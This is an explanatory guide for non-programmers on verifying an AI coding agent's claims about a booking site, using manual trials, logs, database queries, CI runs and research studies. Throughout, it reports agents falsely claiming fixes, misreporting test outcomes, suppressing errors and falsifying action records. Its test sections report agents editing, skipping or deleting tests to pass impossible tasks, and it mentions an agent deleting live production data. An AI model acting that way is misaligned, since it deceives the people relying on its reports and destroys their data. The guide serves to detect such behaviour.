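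A reload doesn't restart the server, either. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* (2026) describes a practice form whose server keeps data only in working memory, and warns that passing the reload check therefore doesn't show that records survive a restart. For the hall, the builder can check for the booking again after the agent next publishes the site, which usually restarts the server.

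If the site refuses the second customer in step 4, the first customer should open the same address again. If that fails too, the link may be broken. A proper refusal is encouraging, but the server might still send private details that the page doesn't display. Someone who can inspect the server's replies has to check for that.

In step 5, as in the recording, both calendars must be open before either customer presses "Book". Afterwards, the builder should reload both devices and confirm that the first booking still exists. In one application that Vir and colleagues tested, adding a second link between tasks silently rewrote the first. A booking site could similarly give the slot to whoever pressed last.

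The builder should test the date check by typing a date, because the calendar may block dates that the server accepts. They should also try moving an existing booking to yesterday, since the rule may apply only to new bookings. Then they should enter a valid date to make sure the site doesn't reject everything.

The email check can pass for the builder and fail for everyone else. Resend, a service that sends emails for applications, provides a test sender that delivers only to the address on the Resend account. Supabase, a database and login service, has a similar restriction on sign-up and password emails. Its built-in sender rejects addresses outside the project's team and currently sends only two messages an hour, according to Supabase's *Send emails with custom SMTP*. One of the two customers should therefore be a friend with no connection to the project. The friend should check the spam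 folder before anyone reports a failure.

### Two repairs that didn't work

The most useful trial after a repair is often to repeat whatever failed. In a case from Yang and colleagues, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added commands to create the tables when the program started, and said that this ensured they would exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent discovered only after that that its routine had created no tables, because it threw away every instruction that began with a comment (a note for human readers), and all the instructions for creating tables did.

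In another case, an agent raised a search service's default number of results from 100 to 20,000. It told the user to refresh the page and search again to see all the serious findings. But the page still requested 100 results every time, which overrode the new default.

Anyone could check the second repair by counting the results, if there were more than 100. With a dozen bookings, the hall's list would look complete whether or not it stopped at 100. The builder could ask the agent to add 150 invented bookings to the development copy. The builder could then make one more under a new name, with a date that should put it last, and look for it at the end of the list.

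Both users were developers, but neither check requires reading code. When a check fails, the builder should tell the agent what they tried, including the address, device, input and time. One user in the same study wrote that they had rerun the build with a new checkpoint and that it was "broken still". Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent's next check should use that checkpoint, since the user already knows it fails.

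### A teacher tests a school trips application

Two papers from 2026 describe a non-developer doing this kind of testing. Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest, wanted an application for managing school trips. She wrote most of the request in Romanian, and Christian Mancas, a computer scientist, added a few technical requirements. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) reports that Google's tool built the application in about seven minutes and that the two of them spent more than 24 hours testing it.

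The tool's summary listed "strict validation rules", including a limit on birth dates. The calendar blocked birth dates before 2013, but the form accepted any date the tester typed, even one in the future. Correcting a student's birth date didn't update the student's age. The testers could also store the same trip twice and move a trip to 2030 or to the year 1.

Mancas and Mancas (2026), in *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, describe how they continued:

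1. Test every requirement in the original request, and every feature that the tool added without being asked.
2. Send the tool all the findings and wait for a new version.
3. Test each finding again, along with any new extras.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing fails, then test the whole application again. If that turns up a problem, return to step 2.

Their first list had 4 general bugs, such as a menu that kept jumping back to the start, and 23 numbered ones. It also asked for improvements, so not everything on it was an error. The numbered bugs break down roughly like this:

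| Kind of bug | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List in an unhelpful order | 11 | Students didn't appear alphabetically |
| Missing information | 5 | The list of unpaid fees left out the birth dates needed to tell apart students with the same name |
| Missing rule | 3 | The form accepted a typed birth date in the future |
| Figures under the wrong headings | 2 | The headings had shifted one column to the left |
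| Value not updated | 1 | A student's age stayed the same after a change of birth date |
| Too much information | 1 | The "current class" column listed every class the student had attended |

Nearly half of these concern sorting, so the total is a poor measure of how serious the faults were. The original request left out two of the three missing rules, such as the rule that a class can't visit two towns on the same day.

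The tool replied to three lists of findings, each time saying it had implemented and verified the requested changes. After the first reply, typed birth dates still bypassed the limits, and Microsoft Access couldn't open the backup file the tool had made for it. The next version fixed the dates but not the backup. After the third reply, the testers accepted one remaining gap in copying from reports, and a full retest of more than 20 hours found no new bugs.

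Testing and repair took more than 56 hours of human work over four rounds, and Cristina Mancas did about 80% of it. The tool ran for 3 hours and 19 minutes. Christian Mancas had earlier written a comparison application by hand in about four hours. The seven-minute build is therefore a poor measure of the total effort. Still, a non-developer found most of these faults without reading code, often after the tool had reported them fixed.

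This is one application, built with one tool, and the tester was a skilled Access user with a developer to help her. Mancas and Mancas call the final version bug-free, but a test that finds no bugs can't show that there are none. They also claim to prove that their method is complete and optimal, yet their proof includes giving up as one way for the process to end. The application was designed for a single user, so the case provides no evidence about double bookings by competing customers or about keeping their records private.

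### When the builder dictates and the agent drives

A trial can be hard for a builder to carry out when the site is not public yet, or when the trial requires a server restart or dozens of completed forms. In that case, the agent can operate the browser while the builder watches and supplies the inputs. Lovable, for example, can open an application in a real browser on request, click its buttons and fill in its forms.

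This gives stronger evidence than a finished recording, because the agent doesn't know the values before it starts. It's weaker than the builder's own trial because the agent still controls the device. A request might read:

> Open the booking page in the development copy and let me watch. Do one step at a time, show me the whole page after each one, and wait for my next instruction. I'll give you the name, date and slot once the form is open. Use the page as a customer would, without editing the database or the code. If something fails, stop and don't fix it yet.

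If the tool has no live view, the agent can send a screenshot after each step, although the builder then sees only what the agent sends. The builder should also write down the expected result before the demonstration. *Your Coding Agent Should Watch Its Own Work Run* includes a deliberately faulty form that displays "Saved N001" while storing a record numbered N002, a fault the builder would miss by checking only the message. In another version, an overlay blocks the "Submit" button, but the correct record is already stored, so checking only the record would miss the problem.

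Once the builder has dictated a name, the agent could also write it straight into the database. The builder can guard against this by personally repeating at least one of the dictated steps with a different name.

### How a trial can mislead

The most likely mistake is to test the wrong copy. On Replit, changes in the editor don't reach the public site until the builder selects "Republish", and the company advises opening the public address afterwards to check the changed behaviour. Lovable also leaves the public pages unchanged until the builder publishes again. But its preview and published site share the same data, so a test booking in the preview would take up a real slot in the hall's diary.

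Lovable's drafts, which are separate versions for trying out an idea, complicate this further. According to Lovable, accepting a draft immediately changes the live database's structure and the server's functions, but visitors keep seeing the old pages until the builder publishes again. Accepting a draft could therefore break the public site before the new pages are published. Lovable recommends publishing right after accepting a draft, and that is also a good time to repeat the trial.

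The published copy of an application may also lack changes that the tool reported as applied. In *AI Studio Publish x GitHub/Vercel*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that this happened often, although the changes appeared when the user published the project through another hosting service. This is one complaint, and the cause is unknown, but opening the public address would reveal the problem.

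A builder can also open the right address and still see an old page, because browsers store copies of pages to load them faster. The stored copy can hide a successful repair or, worse, a new change that broke the page. Pressing Ctrl+Shift+R, or Cmd+Shift+R on a Mac, makes most browsers fetch the page again. The builder can also use a device that has never opened the site, since it has no stored copy.

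One successful booking also leaves many cases untested. In a shop that Vir and colleagues tested, a discount code failed when the basket contained limited-edition items, so a tester with an ordinary basket could have missed the fault. For the hall, the untested case might be a weekly booking or a party that ends after midnight. Old rules also need retesting after a change. In the same study, all three systems let users move a task directly from "not started" to "finished" after a redesign, although an earlier request had forbidden it.

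The hardest failures to catch are the ones the builder has no reason to look for. In the school trips project, the tool's exported database script included a rule that would delete everything linked to a deleted record. Deleting one county could also delete its schools, classes and trips, hundreds of records in all. The tool had added the rule unasked and hadn't mentioned it. Christian Mancas's share of the testing included database exports, but a teacher trying out the forms might never have thought to delete a county. For the village hall, the builder could ask whoever kept the paper diary what used to go wrong, and try those cases too.

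## Logs and database queries

When builders try the village hall's site on their own phones, they see only what reaches the screen and the inbox. If the page shows "Booked!" and no email arrives, they can't tell whether the server tried to send one. They can often find out from the server's log and the database, which they can check without reading code. But the agent wrote the program that produces many of the entries, and often has permission to add or change others.

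### Who writes a log line

A log, as the US standards agency NIST defines it, is a record of the events in an organisation's systems and networks. Each line usually gives a time and a short description. When a customer presses "Book", the hall's log might gain two lines:

```
14:02:11  POST /api/bookings  200
14:02:11  Booking saved, confirmation email sent
```

The hosting company's server recorded the first line, which means that a browser sent data (POST) to the part of the site that handles bookings and the site answered with status code 200 (success). The site's own code printed the second line, using words the agent chose when it wrote the code. The agent may have put that message before the step that sends the email, or never written that step.

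The hosting company Vercel shows both kinds of line together on its log page. According to Vercel's *Runtime Logs*, each line the code prints appears under the request that triggered it. Vercel adds the request's time, address, status code and environment, and the deployment (the published revision) that handled it. It also lists any requests the server made to other services while handling it. If the code printed "confirmation email sent" but Vercel lists no request to an email service, the builder should ask why, though some sites send their emails later in a separate job.

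| Kind of log | What writes it | What a builder could learn | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request log | The hosting company's servers | Whether the phone's request reached the site, and what code came back | Whether the database kept the booking |
| Application log | The site's own code | What the code was doing, if the agent made it print that | Whether the printed words are true |
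| Sign-in log | The login service | Which customer signed in, and when | What that customer could see |
| Database log | The database software | Whether the database rejected a command | Whether the data it accepted was right |
| Build log | The service that prepares a revision for publishing | Whether the preparation finished | Whether the site works |

In Lovable, the builder can find several of these by opening Cloud and then Logs. Lovable's *Logs* describes a menu there for switching between them.

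Status codes in the 400s, which Vercel marks amber, mean the server rejected the request. Codes in the 500s, which it marks red, mean something failed on the server. An amber code doesn't always indicate a problem, because a site that correctly refuses a double booking may return 409, for "conflict".

A failure can also leave no red in the log. If the code prints "could not save booking" as ordinary output, Vercel labels the line as information, so a search for errors would skip it. The code may also discard an error without printing anything. In the incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas studied, agents that couldn't finish a task often suppressed errors when they should have stopped.

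### Pasted text, captured output and the log page

How much trust a log line deserves depends on where the builder reads it. In the chat, it is text that the model wrote. In the transcript, it is output that a tool captured when the agent ran a command. On the hosting company's page, the builder reads it without going through the agent.

In the blog post *Don’t ask if it works. Ask for proof*, the AI coding company Charlie Labs ranks command output as the strongest proof an agent can give, arguing that a model can invent an explanation but can't "fake a terminal output from a command it actually ran".

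That is nearly true by definition, but it helps only if the builder knows that the command ran, because an agent can type a log that looks exactly like captured output. Builders can check by opening the transcript step where the command ran and comparing its output with the text in the chat. Smyth and colleagues similarly relied on tool output to measure what their agents had read.

Captured output is much harder to forge. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that investigators of a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI agents found falsified records of the agents' actions in more than 7% of the transcripts they examined.

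Real output can also be incomplete. Unless the agent asks for more, Vercel's log command returns the latest 100 entries from the past 30 minutes. On a site that produces ten entries a minute, 100 entries cover only ten minutes. An agent could run the command in the afternoon and truthfully report "no errors in the logs" about a fault that happened that morning. On its free plan, Vercel keeps logs for only an hour, so by then nobody could check. The builder should ask for the exact command and the period it covers, or open the log page soon after the event.

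To find their own booking on Vercel's page, a builder can take these steps:

1. Open the public site and the log page in the same browser, make a booking, and write down the time.
2. On the log page, choose the production environment, remove any other filters, and set a period that includes the booking. Vercel displays times in UTC, which is an hour behind British clocks in summer.
3. Press the button that shows only requests from this browser. Vercel recognises them by internet address and browser type, so a colleague's requests from the same office may appear too.
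4. Open the booking request and compare its deployment with the one that the agent says it published.

Searching the Vercel logs for the customer's name probably won't find the request, because the search covers only printed messages and requested web addresses, and a well-made site keeps customers' details out of both. The builder has to match the request by its time. A match shows that this deployment received and answered the request. The builder can look for the booking itself in the database.

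### A query, clause by clause

The hall's database keeps its bookings in a table, with one row for each booking and one column for each detail. A query is a question to the database, usually in a language called SQL. To find out whether two customers hold the same slot, an agent might run this one:

```sql
SELECT customer_name, created_at
FROM bookings
WHERE slot = '2027-03-06 14:00'
  AND status = 'confirmed'
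ORDER BY created_at;
```

| Clause | In plain words | What to ask about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SELECT customer_name, created_at | Show each customer's name and when they booked | Does it leave out a column I need? |
| FROM bookings | Look in the bookings table | Which copy of the database is this? |
| WHERE slot = '2027-03-06 14:00' | Keep only the rows for Saturday 6 March 2027 at 2 pm | Is that the slot I tried? |
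| AND status = 'confirmed' | Of those, keep only confirmed bookings | What other statuses are there? |
| ORDER BY created_at | Put the earliest booking first | Nothing, since it changes only the order |

Suppose the database returns one row, for Barnaby Quillfeather 4907. That answer is true, but two customers may still hold the slot. If the site marks a booking as "pending" until the customer pays, the query's status condition would leave out a second, unpaid booking. The builder can ask the agent to rerun the query with the slot as the only condition and show every column.

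### How a true answer misleads

Other filters are harder to notice. A query that ends with "LIMIT 1" returns at most one row, however many match. Time zones can also act as a filter. If the database stores times in UTC, a 2 pm slot in July is stored as 13:00, so a query for 14:00 finds nothing and the slot looks free. It helps to query first for a row that should be there, such as a booking the builder has just made. If the query doesn't find that booking, an empty result for other bookings doesn't show that they don't exist.

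A count can be ambiguous without the rows it summarizes. Charlie Labs sensibly suggests asking the agent how many duplicates a table contains before adding a rule that forbids them, but a count of zero could also mean that the table is empty. Similarly, if the count for the hall's 2 pm slot is one, the site may have refused the second customer, or it may have given them the slot and erased the first customer's booking. The names in the rows would show which happened. If there are too many rows to read, the agent can send the total with the ten newest.

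The same query can run against a development or production database, depending on which one the agent's session is connected to, so the query alone doesn't show which was checked. On Replit, both databases use a setting called DATABASE_URL, which points to the development database in the agent's sessions. "I checked the database" may therefore refer only to development data. Replit's agent can read a copy of the production data for most apps, but the copy may lag slightly, so a booking made a few seconds ago could be missing from it even if the booking was saved correctly.

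Lovable projects, by contrast, use one database for both building and the published site. Until recently, some had separate Test and Live databases, and publishing copied the table structure but none of the rows. Lovable scheduled that arrangement to end on 23 October 2026 and warned that a project with all its data in Test would be left running on an empty Live database. In such a project, an agent could have shown the builder a full bookings table while customers saw an empty calendar.

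The agent may also have added the row itself. By default, Lovable lets its agent add data to the tables without asking. This is often useful, since a new page is easier to test with sample bookings in it. But a row the agent inserted doesn't show that the booking page can save one. The builder can change the "Add data" permission to "Ask each time".

Supabase recommends giving agents that use its connector read-only access to a single project. Without the single-project limit, the agent can reach every project in the account. Replit doesn't let its agent change the production database, a protection worth having after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live data. None of these settings restricts the site's own code, which the agent wrote and which must be able to save bookings to the database.

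### Opening the table instead

A builder can avoid most of these problems with a table viewer, a page that displays the database much like a spreadsheet. The check combines it with a fresh value:

1. On the public site, make a booking under a name invented on the spot.
2. Open the viewer. On Replit, open the Database tool, select Production and then My Data. On Lovable, open More, then Database, and choose the bookings table.
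3. Refresh the table and clear any filters. Lovable's viewer doesn't update by itself.
4. Find the new name, and compare the slot and the time of the booking with what happened on the phone.
5. Try to book the same slot as a second customer, refresh again, and filter the table by slot. There should be one row, with the first customer's name.

Replit recommends looking for a newly created record to confirm which database the published app writes to, so this check also catches a mix-up of environments. Finding the record is strong evidence that the site saved this booking. It doesn't show who else can read the record, because the builder is viewing it with an owner's access.

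The row totals beside Lovable's table names are approximate, so the builder can't use them to tell whether there is one booking or two. Each page of the table shows at most 100 rows, and the new booking may be on a later page. The list of tables can also include database views, which display data from one or more tables and might leave some rows out. The builder should ask which entry is the table where the site saves bookings.

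Looking at the data is safe as long as the builder doesn't edit anything. Replit opens the production data in read-only mode and has a separate switch for editing. In Lovable, double-clicking a value lets the builder change it in the database that customers use, and deleting a row can't be undone.

Some questions, such as whether any two bookings overlap, are too complicated for the viewer's filters. Replit's *Work with your data* notes that the agent can write and run the SQL. This is convenient, but the agent then controls the query's conditions and the database connection. The builder can instead ask for the query and an explanation of each clause, then paste the query into the platform's own SQL page. A query that starts with SELECT normally only reads data. A builder who only wants an answer shouldn't run one that contains UPDATE, DELETE or DROP, because those commands change or remove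 data.

### Real output behind four wrong reports

Of the 339 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues analysed, 21 misreported the outcome of a check, 12 credited work to the wrong version, and 11 gave a wrong number. These cases are few, but they show how real output can be used to support a false statement.

The "All clean" report relied on a single line filtered from a code checker's output. That line ended with "No fixes applied", which can mean either that the checker found nothing wrong or that it left the faults alone. A build and a translation check had also succeeded, which made the report look well supported. The builder could have asked for the full output again, without the filter. On a log page, the equivalent is to clear the search box before concluding that there are no errors.

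In the "deployed and healthy" case, the health result came from an older revision. Later checks found the old program still running and the new build not yet started. A health check usually tests only whether the running program responds, and a program can respond with the original fault still in it. The builder can avoid this mistake by comparing the revision in the work report with the one on the hosting company's page, then repeating the action that used to fail.

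The user caught the wrong to-do count by asking how four new files could have taken the total from 6 to 14. The agent then listed the files and corrected the project's status file. This mattered because agents in later sessions rely on such files to learn where the work stands. For the village hall, if the agent copies 40 bookings from the paper diary into a table that already holds 120, the new total should be 160. To check this, the builder needs the totals from before and after the work.

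The agent that sent its finished work to the wrong copy of the project was supposed to send it to a branch (a separate line of revisions) in the contributor's own copy, which would have updated a pull request. It sent the work to a new branch in the main project instead.

The user noticed that the pull request's page still showed conflicts with other changes. The agent sent the work again under the branch name it expected, but the page didn't change. The page showed the right revision, without conflicts, only after the agent found the contributor's copy and sent the work there. The first delivery had run without error, so its output didn't show that the work had gone to the wrong place. The user found the problem by looking at the page where the work was supposed to arrive. For the hall's site, that is usually the page at its public address.

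### Records that other companies keep

Another company often keeps its own record of payments, emails and published revisions. The payment company Stripe logs the requests that programs send to an account, according to its *View API request logs*. It also creates an event whenever the account changes, such as when a charge succeeds. An agent with full access to the hall's database could mark every booking as paid, but that wouldn't add a charge to Stripe's records.

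How well this protects the builder depends on what the agent is allowed to do in the account. Stripe warns that anyone with the account's secret key can create charges and issue refunds. An agent with that key could create a charge from a script, leaving a real record of a payment that never went through the booking page. Stripe says its log can separate requests made by hand in the dashboard from requests made by a program, but the script and the hall's site would both count as programs.

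The remedy is a restricted key, which permits only the actions its owner selects. The builder could keep the site's own key separate and give the agent one that can only read payments. But the restriction achieves little if the agent can open the place where the site stores its keys.

Similar limits apply to the other outside records:

| Record | Access that would let an agent create it without a working booking page | How the builder can tie it to a real booking |
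| --- | --- | --- |
| Email provider's list of sent messages | A key that can send email | Look for the message that contains the fresh name |
| Payment company's list of charges | A key that can create charges | Pay an unusual price, such as £1.37, through the page |
| Hosting company's request log | None, since anyone can send a request to a public site | Find the request from the builder's own browser |
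| Hosting company's list of deployments | Permission to publish | Compare the revision, then try the site |

The builder should also check whether the dashboard is showing live or test payments. Stripe issues separate keys for the two, and test payments move no money, so successful test charges don't show that the hall can take a deposit.

Records kept by an outside service can be useful long after the hosting company has deleted its own. Stripe keeps records of requests for 15 months if they create or change something, and for 31 days if they only read data. If a customer complains in March about a payment from December, the builder can still look it up.

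An agent that operates a browser in which the builder is signed in can do whatever the builder can do there, regardless of which key the agent holds. The builder should keep the logins for these accounts from the agent and open the accounts in a browser that the agent doesn't control.

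## Test runs that someone else can repeat

A row in the bookings table shows that the site saved one booking at one moment. The agent may later change the booking code, and few builders will repeat every trial by hand after each change. An automated test is a small program that carries out a trial and compares the result with the expected one. Anyone with a copy of the software can rerun it in seconds, so the builder doesn't have to rely on the agent's run.

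### A test for the double-booking rule

Written out in words, a test for the village hall's rule might do this:

1. Start the site with an empty practice database and create two customers, A and B.
2. As A, book Saturday 6 March 2027 at 2 pm, and check that the site confirms it.
3. As B, request the same slot, and check that the site refuses.
4. Read the bookings table, and check that it holds one booking for that slot, in A's name.
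5. As B, book 4 pm on the same day, and check that the site confirms it.

Step 4 catches a site that displays a refusal but saves the second booking anyway, and step 5 catches a site that refuses everybody. Most projects have dozens or hundreds of tests. The program that runs them, called a test runner, counts four kinds of result:

| Result | Meaning | In the double-booking test |
| --- | --- | --- |
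| Pass | Every check came out as expected | The site refused B and kept A's booking |
| Fail | The test ran, and a check came out wrong | B received a confirmation |
| Skip | The runner left the test out, usually because someone had marked it to be ignored | Nobody tried to book anything |
| Error | Something broke before the test could finish its checks | The practice database didn't start |

A skipped test or an error doesn't show whether the code works, but it's easy to mistake for a pass. Zafar (2026), in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked*, complains that most agent set-ups treat "the check didn't finish" as success, because a test that ran out of time reported no failure. Gao found a case where a model's edit crashed the runner before it reached either of the two requested sets of tests, and the model still reported the fault as fixed. When Gao ran a helper program on a computer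 that lacked the tool it needed for running tests, the program could still finish with "all tests clean". So the builder should check how many tests passed, not only that none failed.

The five steps also send B's request after A's, so they don't test what happens when both customers press "Book" at the same instant. If the site then accepts both, it has a fault called a race condition. Catching it takes a separate test that sends the two requests together many times. If the site wrongly accepts both in 5% of attempts, a single attempt will miss the fault 95% of the time, while 50 attempts have a 92% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95^50).

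Such tests are easy to get wrong. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, describes one that should have recreated a race condition between two requests but never triggered it. A builder can ask the agent to print the start and finish times of both requests, which should overlap.

### When one agent writes the code and the tests

Coding agents usually write the tests along with the code, and they can usually change a test that fails. In one build, Zilberfeld's agent declared a test wrong and rewrote it seven times. Some of those rewrites may have been right, since tests contain mistakes too. But as Zilberfeld points out, only the run is repeatable. The agent's judgment that the test was wrong, rather than the code, is an opinion.

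A run can come out green (all passes) for several bad reasons:

| What happened to the test | Why the run still looks good | What a builder can notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent deleted it | A missing test can't fail | The total has fallen |
| The agent marked it to be skipped | Most summaries don't count skips as failures | The number of skips has risen |
| The agent changed the expected result | The test now approves the fault | A test file appears in the list of changed files |
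| The agent wrote it to match the code | Code and test contain the same mistake | The test's steps, in plain words, don't match the requirement |
| It runs against a mock | The stand-in behaves as the test needs | The same action fails in the real application |
| The agent changed the runner's settings | The runner omits a test, or repeats it until it passes | A settings file appears in the list of changed files |

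The last row comes from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which lists changes to time limits, retries, test selection and CI settings among the ways agents game their tests. Retries are legitimate when a network is unreliable, but they hide intermittent faults. A test that fails half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

A mistake shared by the code and its tests is probably the hardest to spot, because nobody has tampered with anything. Suppose the agent assumes that a slot is taken only once the customer has paid. Its code will let one customer book a slot that another has reserved but not paid for, and its tests will all pass if every booking in them is paid. In a database project that Yang and colleagues studied, the user wanted the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) on new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent announced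 "All tasks complete", but the tests didn't show whether the code worked for tables that already had a certain kind of key, and for those tables the program stopped before it reached the indexes.

Another problem is that a test can pass against a mock even when the real program fails. The plug-in that hung for the user had passed its test in 19 milliseconds, but it had started up against a mock, so the test never touched the real program's services. Likewise, step 3 of the hall's test would pass with a mock database that always returns "slot taken", whatever the real database does. Mocks are still useful for keeping tests from charging real cards or emailing real customers. A test of the double-booking rule can safely use a mock email service, but it should use a real database with practice data.

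### How often models exploit tests

When a model passes ordinary tests, it's hard to tell whether it solved the task or exploited the tests. To avoid this problem, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions. Doing so means failing the tests, so a model can pass only by exploiting them.

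GPT-5, a 2025 model, passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks taken from large real projects, but only 2.9% of the equivalent set of short, self-contained problems. To pass, some models mostly edited the tests, although the researchers had forbidden it. Others wrote code that behaved differently when the tests ran it.

Newer models still do this on the short problems. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave these problems to three Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All of these passes came on tasks with a single altered test, and none on tasks whose tests contradicted each other.

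For a builder, Ghosh's more useful finding is that the models disclosed their exploits when asked. The three models produced 55 exploits, 9 of them in extra runs where a notice had warned the model that an AI reviewer would read the transcript. Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 while they worked. Ghosh then asked each model for a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know, and all 55 reports disclosed the exploit. Agents did far worse in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, where most that had skipped files misled the user even though the request had asked about scope. This may be because Ghosh's tasks were short and the models had only one thing to admit. The request for a report takes a few seconds to paste, so it's worth including anyway.

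The rates vary a lot with the task. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative results from another benchmark, where Opus 5.5 took shortcuts in about 30% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in about 10%. In one of that benchmark's environments, adding a line that told Fable 5.2 this was a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate from 34% to 7%. A low rate on such a test may understate how often the model takes shortcuts in ordinary work. Exploits also appear in tasks that weren't designed to tempt a model. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI systems, searched the logs of its own agent tests and found cases where agents had gamed the scoring.

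Instructions help, at least with some models. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's rate on one set of short problems from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain if a test looked wrong, and not to shape the code around the tests. On the large projects, wording mattered less, with 66% under loose instructions and 54% under strict ones. There, letting GPT-5 flag the task for a human and stop brought the rate down to 9%, but this did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. A builder could adapt both ideas:

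> If a test seems wrong, stop and tell me why. Don't change, skip or delete a test without asking me, and don't write code just to get a particular test to pass.

### Passes that disappear on another machine

Continuous integration (CI) runs the tests on a fresh copy of the project whenever the code changes. The CI machine starts without the leftover files, different settings or different versions of underlying programs that may be on the agent's computer.

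In *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, Holloran (2026), a developer who had run a group of coding agents for five months, describes a day when two agents each reorganised a project's CI settings and reported that all tests passed. Both changes failed in CI within minutes because some tests read the settings file and looked for names the agents had changed. One agent admitted that it had read only the end of the test output.

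In most of Holloran's other cases, the agents had honestly run the wrong checks:

- CI ran an extra audit for duplicated and overcomplicated code, which 2 of 7 changes failed in one batch.
- CI also checked that the code used each kind of data consistently, and the agent's usual commands didn't.
- A fault appeared only when the hosting service prepared the production version.
- A fresh copy needed a set-up step before its tests would run.
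- All 3,933 tests passed on a machine with an older version of Node, the program that runs the code, but one of them failed twice in CI.

Holloran now makes the agents run the same commands as CI and paste the exact summary line, such as "Tests 3933 passed (3933)". Comparing that line with the CI log takes about five seconds. Holloran concedes that an agent could still invent the line, but the failures in this account were careless summaries, not deception. This is one developer's experience, with no overall failure rate, but the causes are ordinary enough that a builder should expect to run into some of them.

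### Reading the CI page

A builder who can't read code can still check a CI run:

1. **Set it up once.** Ask the agent to have CI run every test on a fresh copy each time it saves a revision, using a real practice database.
2. **Open the page directly.** On GitHub, runs are under the project's Actions tab. A screenshot or pasted log has passed through the agent.
3. **Match the revision.** The short code on the run should be the one in the work report, and the one that the builder is about to publish.
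4. **Read the totals.** Compare passes, failures, skips and errors with the previous run. If the last run had 48 passes and the agent has added a double-booking test, there should now be 49. With 48 passes and one skip, the new test may be the one that didn't run.
5. **Find the test by name.** Ask the agent what it called the double-booking test, then search the run's log for it. Some logs list only failures, in which case the agent can switch on the full list.
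6. **Look at the names of the changed files.** Ask for the reason if they include existing tests or CI settings, which GitHub projects keep in a folder called ".github/workflows".

The builder should check again just before publishing. One of Holloran's changes passed at 03:13 and failed at 03:20 with no new code, because one of the checks used a public list of security holes and someone had added an entry in between.

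### Undoing the change to test the test

A green run doesn't show whether the double-booking test could ever fail. Willison gives programmers a simple rule for this, which is that a test should fail if they take out the change it covers. The builder can ask the agent to demonstrate it:

> On a separate branch, restore the booking code to how it was before this change. Leave every test and the CI settings as they are now. Let CI run, and tell me the branch name so I can find the run myself. Don't merge or publish this branch.

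| Result on that branch | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Only the double-booking test fails, because B received a confirmation | The test can detect the missing rule |
| Everything passes | The test doesn't check the rule, or the agent didn't undo the change |
| The test ends in an error | The old code no longer fits with the rest, so the test never reached the rule |
| Many tests fail | The agent removed more than the rule |

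The failure message matters as much as the failure itself, because it shows why the test failed. If the change included the whole booking page, undoing it removes the page, and any test of the page will fail. The builder should then ask the agent to remove only the code that refuses the second booking.

This check shows that the test result depends on the change, but the test may be checking the wrong thing. The Django repair from Gao's study flushed after every piece of text but left the "flush" command itself doing nothing. It would still have passed this check, because the official test failed on the original code and passed with the repair, so undoing the repair would have made the test fail again.

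A correct repair by another model gave the same results on that test, so you couldn't tell the good repair from the bad one by the results alone. The bad repair also broke writing to destinations that accept text but have no flush function. This used to work but now caused a crash.

A test of the hall's emails could have the same weakness. Suppose it makes a booking, cancels it, and checks that the site sent an email. The booking confirmation satisfies that check even if no cancellation notice goes out. The builder can ask the agent, "Could anything else in this test make the check pass?" Clearing the record of sent emails just before the cancellation fixes the problem. Gao exposed the faulty repair in essentially the same way.

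If the CI run is green, the revision matches and the test fails for the right reason when the change is undone, the builder has good evidence that this revision refuses a second booking in the case the test covers. The production copy may still have different settings or data, and the real email service may reject the message. Willison tells programmers never to skip the manual trial just because an automated test exists, because he has regretted skipping it almost every time.

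### Scenarios the agent hasn't seen

Even a genuine test covers only the cases someone thought of, and an agent that can see those cases may build for little else. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the gap between seen and unseen cases can be. It gave coding agents 25 tasks that involved building or improving other AI agents, meaning programs that use a model for one recurring job, such as translating scientific papers. Ten tasks started from nothing, ten added features to an existing product, and five required a higher score on a set measure.

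In the ten tasks that started from scratch, the coding agent received the full written requirement and two example cases. It could submit up to ten versions and see how each scored on the examples. The researchers then froze the program and tested it on six new cases that the requirement also covered.

Five models did each of these tasks once, for a total of 50 runs. Eleven runs finished with at least 90 points out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the new cases. The average for all 50 runs was 11.2, so a high score on the examples wasn't a sign of a better program. In the clearest case, Qwen3.6 built a database tool that recognised phrases from its two examples and ran queries written for those phrases. It finished with 96 points and failed all six new cases.

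More examples didn't solve the problem. In a small follow-up with three runs per condition, increasing the examples from two to four barely changed the average for PDF translation (34.3 and 33.2) and lowered the average for making presentations from 33.5 to 15.2. Instructions to invent more cases and test on them raised the PDF average from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the normal variation between runs.

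These programs are much harder to build than a booking site. Of the 270 trials on new cases that left a detailed record, 157 produced no valid result, mostly because the program crashed or ran out of time. The 9.9 therefore reflects crashes and timeouts as well as fitting to the examples, and it is weak evidence of how many of the hall's features would fail.

Wang and colleagues also compared the coding agents' final reports with the records, for the tasks that started from nothing and the five that asked for a higher score. Of those 75 runs, 61 ended with a report:

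| The report | Number | Contradicted by the records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

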